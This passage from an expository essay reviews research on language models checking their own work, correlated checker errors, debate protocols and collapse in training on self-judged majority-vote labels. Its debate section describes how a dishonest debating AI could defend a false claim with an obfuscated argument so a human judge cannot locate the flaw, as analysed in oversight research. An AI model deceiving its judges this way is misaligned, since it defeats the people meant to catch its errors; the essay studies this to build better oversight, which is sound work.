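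Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 with sound programs as the checker in a loop of up to 15 rounds, similar to LLM-Modulo's. They used 100 Game of 24 problems, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, and 100 graph colouring problems, in which the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.

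| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Sound program as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Blocks World, disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% |

In graph colouring, the problem was mostly false rejection. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings, so the loop discarded good solutions and continued until it ran out of rounds, usually ending with a worse one. In Blocks World, the exception in the table, GPT-4 improved its results by checking its own plans.

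Stechly and colleagues also removed the feedback and asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, stopping when the sound program accepted an answer. GPT-4 solved 40% of the colouring problems this way, about as many as with feedback. The gain came from having the program check the answers, and the explanations in the feedback added little or nothing.

Developers now train models on long chains of reasoning, and many models have learned to check their work as they go. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. The verifier that Shao and colleagues trained agreed well with experts on Olympiad proofs. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, gained 10.0 points on one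 mathematics contest and 6.7 on another after training on answers that it had checked itself. So "cannot self-correct" is no longer a fair description of language models in general, but the results from 2023 and 2024 are still a good reason to measure a model's judgment before relying on it.

### Finding the right answer among eight

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had two newer models write eight answers to each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 of the problems (54.7%). When it had to choose one of its eight answers, it chose a right one on 36 problems (41.9%). On the other 11, it chose a wrong answer even though at least one of the eight was right.

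Jain calls this drop a cliff, and reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered only 36% of the possible improvement and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. But this means self-evaluation did help. If Jain measures the possible improvement from the accuracy of a single answer, GPT-5.4-mini must have started at about 35%, and choosing among its own answers added about seven points. The model chose correct answers more often than chance, though much less often than it would have with an answer key.

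The other findings rest on very few problems. A stronger checker from another model family raised the score by 3.5 points over self-selection, or three of the 86 problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. Jain also argues that the cliff widens as models become better at solving problems, but a comparison of two generators can't establish a trend.

### Checking relatives and strangers

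Lu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 37 models from seven families and nine sets of problems, ranging from sudoku and contest mathematics to general knowledge. They had models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. They confirmed that it predicts what happens when a generator keeps trying until the checker accepts a solution, at least over ten attempts.

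For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked solutions from others in their family, and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or another model in their family. Lu and colleagues also compared different models' solutions and found that checkers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own.

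This does not prove that strong models are unable to detect their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues point out that a model that has already checked its work while solving a problem has less to gain from checking again, so a small gain may partly reflect that earlier check. The comparison across families also averages over many generators, some of them weak, and Song and colleagues found that weaker generators make mistakes that are easier to catch. A strong model would therefore look better at checking other models' work than its own even if it had no bias.

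*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models judge individual steps in solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems, and its results are similarly difficult to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may therefore have missed its own errors because they were harder to see, rather than because it was biased toward its own work.

### The same mistake twice

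*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations better than the other studies do. Six models answered questions about scans and other medical images from five datasets. Every model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The statistical analysis accounted for some checkers being more lenient than others and some generators making more convincing mistakes.

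All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker accepted half of another model's wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted about 70% of its own, and 8.53 would mean about 90%.

The checkers were also lenient overall, accepting 71.0% of wrong answers when judging their own work, averaged over models and datasets. But these are fairly small models on a kind of task they find hard, and Jin and colleagues found false acceptance 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. The 71% is therefore weak evidence of how a frontier model judges a proof. The preference for a model's own errors is more likely to carry over, because its cause isn't specific to medicine: whatever made the model misread the scan the first time is still present when it checks its answer.

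Jin and colleagues tried hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem afresh. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. Agreement between two attempts by one model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Some of a language model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, so asking the same question several times exposes them. Others are the same every time. As models get larger, the varying mistakes become much rarer, but the repeated ones stay about as common or even increase. Methods that look for disagreement between a model's own answers therefore miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes. The best reason to use a second model is that the repeated mistakes often differ from one model to another.

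### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the errors are correlated, the chance is higher. For two checkers with the same rate of false acceptance, p, and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the chance that both accept a false claim is

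p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the probability that both checkers accept a false claim is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. When the first checker accepts a false claim, the second also accepts it 55% of the time.

The table applies this to the 1,000 conjectures from the first section, of which 950 are false and 50 true. In this simplified example, both checkers accept all the true ones.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Out of 950 | Share of accepted claims that are true |
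|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 10 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | about 18 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 52 | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 95 | 34% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two checkers' errors nearly doubles the number of false claims that both accept. At a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing, because it accepts the same false claims as the first. Developers can measure the correlation by giving both checkers the same claims, all known to be false, and counting how many both accept. They can't calculate it from each checker's error rate alone.

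### Where independence can come from

The easiest way to get a checker that makes different mistakes is to use a model from another family. Lu and colleagues' results favour this, and different models often repeat different mistakes. But the checker also has to be capable enough. Song and colleagues found that the gain from checking grows with the checker's ability and shrinks with the generator's, and that a smaller model checking a larger one may add nothing. The developers of the strongest model may therefore have to choose between a checker that shares its mistakes and one that is too weak to find them. Models from every family may also share misconceptions that are common on the internet.

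Giving a model different information can also help it find errors. Aletheia's verifier caught more mistakes when it was given the finished solution without the reasoning behind it. In the medical study, asking a narrower question worked better than hiding the answer, which wasn't enough. Jin and colleagues had the model turn a disagreement between two answers into one visual question, such as which side of the image a finding was on. A fresh copy of the model then answered that question from the image without being shown either answer. In a trial, this check threw out 23.9% of the wrong answers that had been accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The result is modest, but it shows that a model can catch some of its own errors when it is directed to the right detail.

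If a tool can check the claim, it is usually better still. For graph colouring, Stechly and colleagues used a sound checker, a short loop that compares the colours at the two ends of each link. It makes none of GPT-4's mistakes because it works in a completely different way. A language model that writes and runs such a program gets most of this benefit, although the program it writes can still test the wrong thing.

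The last source is an incentive to refute. A model asked whether an answer looks right can agree without penalty, while one rewarded for finding a real error has a reason to keep looking. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a contest between models on this principle. An answer stands unless a rival model points out a specific error that others can check, such as a lemma that has a counterexample or a mistake in one line of algebra. A panel of other models judges the alleged error, and if the panel isn't unanimous, a person decides. Neither the panel nor the person has to understand the whole solution.

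Marro and colleagues state that a confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, while an answer that survives criticism may just have faced weak critics.

### Debate and the hidden flaw

Debate is the most developed way of rewarding refutation. In the original 2018 proposal, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who wins. The attacker picks a part of the argument to dispute, the defender breaks that part into smaller claims, and they repeat this until the dispute is about something the person can check directly. In a dispute over a large piece of software, for example, the final question might be which version of a library is installed.

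Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 discuss school mathematics problems by reading and criticizing one another's answers. After nine responses, the group's accuracy was 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. The copies had the same weaknesses and were not rewarded for proving one another wrong.

In real debate, a dishonest debater can win by making an argument too hard to refute. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the defender claims that a huge number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The defender splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The attacker can run a quick test to show that x isn't prime, but to point to the flaw it would have to find a factor, and no one knows a fast way to do that.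 The defender may not know where the flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover states a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the smaller claims are true.
3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
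4. The debate continues with that claim. The prover gains if the estimator's next probabilities are inconsistent with the last ones in the direction it named, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
5. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover then has to find a range where 90% is wrong. Suppose it picks one and claims that the probability is too low. If the debate ended there, the prover would gain 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range has no factor and lose 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. So the prover gains nothing on average from a flaw it can't locate, and the estimator only has to report its uncertainty honestly.

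Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can keep a lying prover's average reward in this game close to zero. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step, so each step can have only a few. They also prove that an honest prover can earn a positive reward if it has the answers to the smaller claims and its argument is stable.

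Stability means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number (not a correlation). Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to be right is far more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails can be as high as 100%, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the drug claim and a million for the proof.

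Debate of this kind is therefore poorly suited to long proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and argue only about the rest. The main theorem in the first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who weren't on the original paper found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version, says that a stable argument exists whenever the claim rests on enough independent pieces of evidence, because a few errors then can't overturn the majority. Shared errors are again a problem, since ten studies that used the same faulty instrument are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and somebody has to notice that. Brown-Cohen and Irving list it as an open question whether human judges can.

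Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the post but didn't think it should change many minds about how serious the problem is. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might hide a flaw. Barnes thinks the hard part is accepting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the new rules still reject those. Irving added in the same discussion that the two debaters need to know roughly the same things, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

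### What happened when researchers trained debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using questions about long passages of text. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to earn reward in the debates.

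Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou blame the failures on a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning, not on the models' size. I don't think the experiment can show that. Training hardly changed the prover's behaviour, which isn't surprising, since the prover was updated only about 20 times in 100 iterations. The models also couldn't break a claim into relevant parts, so they never really played the game that the theorems describe. Guan and Hou say that the results don't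 refute the theory, and they didn't test any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. There is a proof that prover-estimator debate rewards honesty under certain assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that models can learn to play it.

### A test for a given field

The studies above disagree partly because they cover different tasks. Models can often improve their own answers in mathematics and logic, can barely do so on trivia, and did badly on medical images. A developer who wants to know whether a model can judge claims in a particular field has to test it in that field.

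The test needs a few hundred or a few thousand claims of the kind the pipeline produces, with outside evidence about which are true. The false claims should be real mistakes by the current generator, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot, and an older generator's errors are probably easier. The checker judges all the claims, and the developers compare how often it accepts this generator's errors with how often it accepts other models' errors. They should also compare the checker's results with those of a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, since Huang and colleagues found that voting can beat a more elaborate method.

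If 5% of the generator's conjectures are true and the developers want 95% of the accepted ones to be true, a checker that accepts 90% of true claims can accept at most about 0.25% of false ones. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, they would have to test the checker on about 1,200 false claims and find that it accepts none. If it passed, and kept passing as the generator improved, most people who now insist on a sound checker would have little reason to object to its use as a filter in that field. The developers would need a checker from outside the pipeline if this one caught errors from other sources but kept accepting the generator's own, even if its overall accuracy was high.

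Such a test is feasible in mathematics because Lean can supply many of the labels. In a field where each label takes a month in the laboratory, labeling 1,200 false claims would take a hundred years of laboratory time, so developers will have to rely on much smaller tests and accept more doubt about the checker.

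## Does training on self-judged answers reinforce errors?

When outside labels are scarce, developers can have a model grade its own answers and then train it on the grades. This is riskier than using the model only as a filter, because training changes the model that produces both the next answers and the next grades. When a filter accepts a false claim, the generator stays the same, so its next claim is no more likely to be false.

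Researchers have studied this question mostly on mathematics problems with short final answers. They can hide the answer key from the model during training and use it afterwards to see which of the model's judgments were wrong. Their results seem to conflict. Several groups report that models improve for a while and then collapse, while another finds that the effects of wrong judgments largely cancel out.

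### Training on the most frequent answer

The usual method is majority-vote reward. The model answers a problem many times, and a program finds the most frequent final answer. Attempts that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. That answer is a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct although nobody has checked it. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies this method to the same problems the model is tested on.

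Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer to a problem 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and another wrong answer 10% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward does to these probabilities. If p is the probability of the majority answer, training fully on the current vote would change it to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

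Here e is about 2.718, and β sets how heavily training penalizes departures from the current model. If β is 1, the rule multiplies the majority answer's probability by e and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. In the example, the majority answer's 50 becomes about 136, which brings the total to about 186, so the right answer's share falls from 40% to 40/186, or about 21.5%.

| | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
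|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After one round | 73.1% | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| After two rounds | 88.1% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| After three rounds | 95.3% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

At the start, the right answer was nearly as common as the wrong one, but after two rounds the wrong one is nine times as common. If the majority answer had been right, the same arithmetic would have raised its probability from 50% to 95.3%, because the rule depends only on how often each answer appears. This effect is what He and colleagues call sharpening. They prove that a model whose majority answer never changes ends up giving that answer every time.

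Sharpening can raise test scores without teaching the model to solve anything new. A model that gets a problem right 60% of the time will get it right nearly every time after sharpening, but picking the most common of its original answers would have worked almost as well.

The table simplifies real training, where each update moves the model only part of the way toward the majority answer, and a vote among a limited number of answers can miss the model's most likely answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this sampling error from the error that occurs when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Sampling error can help in that second case. In the example, the right answer would win a vote among 64 attempts about one time in five.

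In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three small models trained on self-judged answers. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. After training, they were less accurate on 21.6% and had learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on other problems outweighed the losses.

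They also examined the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on. Early in training, the right answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems, but by the final third it received almost none. The leading answer changed for a while before a wrong answer got ahead and the reward kept it there, unlike in the table, where the wrong answer led from the start.

### A model that writes its own questions

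Test-time reinforcement learning still needs a list of problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, present a system, first released in 2025, that does without one. R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model, a questioner and a solver, which train in turns:

1. The questioner writes problems and the solver answers each one several times. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree with the most frequent one. It gets less reward for questions whose wording resembles that of others in the batch.
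2. The questioner writes a new set of problems. A filter keeps those on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree, which removes problems that seem too easy or too hard.
3. The solver trains on the remaining problems with majority-vote reward, and the cycle starts again.

R-Zero has no outside check on its questions or answers. Dong and Ma's self-play prover has a similar pair of roles, but Lean checks every proof.

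*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels falls from 79% to 63% during training. It reports a similar fall for VisPlay, which generates questions about images, from 72% to 61% over three rounds. The questioner earns its reward by dividing the solver's votes, and a divided vote is more likely to be wrong. Label accuracy can therefore fall just because the questions get harder, so these figures don't prove that the solver is getting worse. Even so, by the end of training, more than a third of R-Zero's labels reward a wrong answer.

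Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that many of R-Zero's questions have no right answer, which is a more basic problem. They took 200 questions from each of the first five rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. A question was invalid if, for example, it left out a necessary condition or contradicted itself. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

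The filter made this worse. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. A likely reason is that a missing condition leads the solver to make different assumptions on different attempts, so its answers disagree. The filter can't distinguish this disagreement from the kind a hard but sensible question produces.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by building two training sets of 1,273 questions, 766 of which were valid and appeared in both. The remaining 507 were invalid in the first set. For the second, GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics tests before training, 46.54 after training on the first set, and 49.91 after training on the second, so the invalid questions removed nearly all the benefit of training. The repairs may have improved the questions in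 other ways too, but this is still fairly direct evidence that bad questions contribute to the decline.

The questions also became repetitive. In a sample from the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it split questions of the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues built R-Quest to fix both faults. Its solver can answer "invalid", and if it does so in more than half of nine attempts, the questioner gets a negative reward and the system drops the question from the solver's training. To discourage repetition, a copy of the original model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the questioner gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same problem. The table shows the results of a ten-round comparison that started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

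| | Average on seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.17 |
| R-Zero at its best, in round three | 49.10 |
| R-Zero after ten rounds | 34.60 |
| R-Quest after ten rounds | 51.92 |

R-Quest still uses the solver's majority answer as a pseudo-label, yet with better questions its loop ran for ten rounds without collapsing. It also relied on an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, so it was not purely self-judging. Before the loop began, the solver learned to recognize invalid questions from data for which GPT-5.6-Sol had supplied the validity labels and the reference answers to valid questions. Some of that data went back into the solver's training in every round. The experiment therefore shows that a modest amount of external feedback can keep such a loop going, but not whether the loop could continue without it.

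### Gains followed by collapse

Models also collapse when trained on ordinary problem sets, so invalid questions can't be the whole explanation. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote in one run and the true answers in another. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers on three sets of contest problems. Later, the majority-vote model's answers agreed with one another more and more while their accuracy fell.

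They then varied four training settings and tried five kinds of self-generated reward, including several that reward confidence. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to about 1,000 updates but didn't prevent it.

Over 600 updates, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's majority answers became less accurate. In one test, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, all of those answers were still wrong, but the model had improved on two contests that it hadn't trained on.

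Self-judged training can therefore reinforce a wrong answer to a particular problem, as in the worked example, and it can also ruin the model's general ability. The run with 32 problems did only the first, but that alone is serious for a pipeline that stores its answers as results.

The outcome also depends on what the model already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority-vote reward helped only models with extra mathematical training. One general model improved on science questions at first, but after 500 updates it collapsed towards giving the same output for every question. In a separate experiment, they replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama models did clearly worse once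 half were wrong.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether collapse comes from wrong labels or from some other effect of rewarding agreement. It compared three ways of training three Qwen3 models: on true answers, on majority-vote pseudo-labels, and on the same kind of pseudo-labels with every wrong one masked so that it had no effect. Performance rose and then fell sharply when the models trained on all the pseudo-labels, but stayed stable when the wrong ones were masked.

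The masked run still rewarded agreement whenever the majority was right, so agreement alone doesn't cause the collapse. Wang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels declined before performance dropped, as one would expect if wrong labels make the model worse and a worse model produces more wrong labels. Masking isn't a practical remedy, because knowing which labels to mask requires an answer key.

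### Why wrong labels can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about majority-vote reward. Co-author Chengsong Huang also worked on R-Zero and R-Quest. The paper starts from results that the worked example can't explain, such as test-time reinforcement learning raising one model's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only made the model's most common answer to each problem more common, majority-vote accuracy would hardly change.

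The worked example treats a problem as if the model trained on it alone. In practice, each problem in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and training adds the gradients together to make one adjustment. This adjustment changes the model's answers to every problem because all problems share the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that at practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest.

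A wrong label has little effect on the problem it was assigned to. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The researchers estimate that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

What matters is whether the errors from different problems add up. Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the update that true labels would have produced on the same answers. Part of it points in the same direction as the true-label update, perhaps with a different length, which is like changing the step size. The remainder is at right angles to the true-label update and pushes the model somewhere else. They call this remainder misdirection, and measure its length, R, as a fraction of the length of the true-label update:

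R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority answer. The typical size of one problem's misdirected error is s_e, and the typical size of one problem's true-label gradient is s_g. The alignment between different problems' directions is ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the true-label gradients. It is 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

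Misdirection grows with the number and size of the errors and how closely they align, and shrinks as the true-label gradients reinforce one another. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), they partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the useful part of the update eventually grows in proportion to the batch size. The table gives R for an example in which 30% of the majority answers are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to a value measured in Qwen3-4B-Base.

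| Problems in the batch | R if errors are unrelated | R if errors are as aligned as the true-label gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Larger batches can remove the effect of unrelated errors, even if 30% of the labels are wrong, but not the effect of errors that share a direction.

Wilson and colleagues then measured the gradients in five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They split the problems into two halves and compared update directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two true-label updates don't match perfectly when they come from different problems, so the comparison tests whether majority-vote updates match true-label updates less well than true-label updates match each other. The last column estimates the cosine after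 correcting for the limited number of problems.

| Model | True labels against true labels | Majority vote against true labels | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values slightly above 1 reflect measurement error. On average, majority-vote and true-label updates pointed in the same direction in all five models. The errors in Qwen3-4B-Base were about as unrelated to one another as those from a completely random reward.

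Another test varied the pattern of errors while keeping their number about the same. Wilson and colleagues took answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of the true rewards, so that some right answers counted as wrong and some wrong ones as right. In one version they chose which rewards to reverse at random, and in the other they reversed the rewards of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones.

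| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, chosen at random | Corrected cosine, chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random errors left the update's direction intact, even at a rate of 30%. The same number of errors chosen by length turned it slightly away from the true-label direction. A judge's error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a pipeline can safely train on its verdicts. A judge that is wrong fairly often but in unrelated ways may do less harm than a more accurate one that always favours long, confident arguments. An off-the-shelf reward model (a trained judge that outputs scores) came out at 0.982 in the same experiment, which is close to 1, but a larger batch would not remove the difference.

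Updates from majority-vote reward and true labels agreed, but the final results differed. After 20 updates, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote reward and to 84.5% with true labels. In a separate comparison, doubling the batch size didn't close the gap, so ordinary batch noise doesn't explain it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that matching directions at each step don't guarantee the same outcome. The errors of successive updates also shared a small component and built up slightly faster than random steps would.

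The training runs were also short, at only 20 updates. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after 1,000 updates, so a model could pass this test and still fail later. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when the same misconception affects many problems, or when the model revisits the same problems until the errors accumulate.

### When errors share a direction

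*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation of how errors that hardly matter at first could end in collapse. In its model, each problem has two possible answers, and the strength of the preference between them is the sum of a part specific to that problem and a part shared by all problems. The shared part might represent a habit such as preferring short answers or a particular number.

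With N training problems, the part specific to each problem gets only 1/N of the training, while rewards from every problem train the shared part. Sampling noise gives the shared part a small initial push towards one answer. While the model is undecided on most problems, this push makes that answer win more votes, which brings more reward and strengthens the push. Once the model is confident about a problem, the shared push has little effect on it. With more problems, the model takes longer to become confident about each one, so the push has more time to grow.

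The result is a critical number of problems, approximately

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G).

Here δ is the size of the initial push, λ is the strength of the shared part, and G is larger when the model is less certain at the start. Doubling λ cuts the critical number, N_c, to roughly a quarter. In one set of simulations, N_c was about 536. Below it, the model sharpened each answer separately and accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so the majority-vote reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

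Ding then trained a small neural network to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. A version designed so that no parameter change could push all its answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added back a parameter that could do this, the network collapsed again, more often as the parameter's influence increased. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Its predictions fell on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

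In both papers, errors are dangerous when their effects add up in a shared direction. The results are also compatible, because Wilson and colleagues measured updates early in training and found almost no shared direction among the errors, while Ding shows how a very small one can grow over time until it dominates. The slight build-up of errors between successive updates in the Qwen run could be the start of such growth, but nobody has taken these measurements on a language model for long enough to find out.

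Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, while Ding suggests training on small groups of problems but has not tested this. The experiments by He and colleagues support Ding's suggestion. Each of their runs had 600 updates with 32 problems at a time, or 19,200 problem visits. The run with 32 problems repeated each one 600 times and remained stable. The run with 16,384 problems used most of them about once, and its labels still went wrong. Repetition therefore can't be the main cause of general collapse, although it may well be what entrenches wrong answers to individual problems.

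### What outside labels add

Self-judged training can improve accuracy even when it doesn't match training on true labels. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged each of its own solutions several times and was trained only on those it judged fairly consistently. The best self-judged method raised the accuracy of the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, from 31.0% to 44.8%, compared with 53.3% for training on true labels. With several turns of feedback and revision, the 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with true labels.

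In another of their comparisons, a model already trained on its own verdicts gained much more from a round of true labels from outside than from a second round of self-judging. The first self-judged round brought the smaller model to 40.7%. A second self-judged round raised that to 43.3% at best, while a second round with true labels raised it to 53.2%.

Developers may not need a true label for every problem. Wang and colleagues obtained true labels for 20% of the problems, using small classifiers to choose those where a correction would change training most. The classifiers also discarded pseudo-labels that looked unreliable but didn't justify obtaining a true label. This method consistently beat training on majority-vote answers alone and closed much of the gap with full supervision. The choice of problems mattered. In a preliminary experiment, labeling randomly chosen problems did not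 prevent collapse.

A program can sometimes supply the missing feedback. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote becomes a reward, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining more votes each round. For questions about images, Heakl and colleagues have the model list simple facts, such as the objects in a photograph and their colours. Fixed programs then write a question from the list and calculate its answer. The model checks only the individual facts, which is easier than judging the whole answer. Human raters found 94% of the calculated answers correct, compared with 76% of majority-vote labels. With this method, a 2-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.18 points across ten tests, compared with 1.01 for the best competing self-training method.

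The training reward is no use as a warning of collapse, because it keeps rising as the answers get worse. Lin and colleagues propose tracking how often the majority answer changes from one update to the next, which requires no labels. A sharp drop in this rate means the model is settling on its answers. But the drop looks much the same whether those answers are right or wrong, so developers still need some problems with known answers held out of training.

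## Does a machine-checked proof establish the announced claim?

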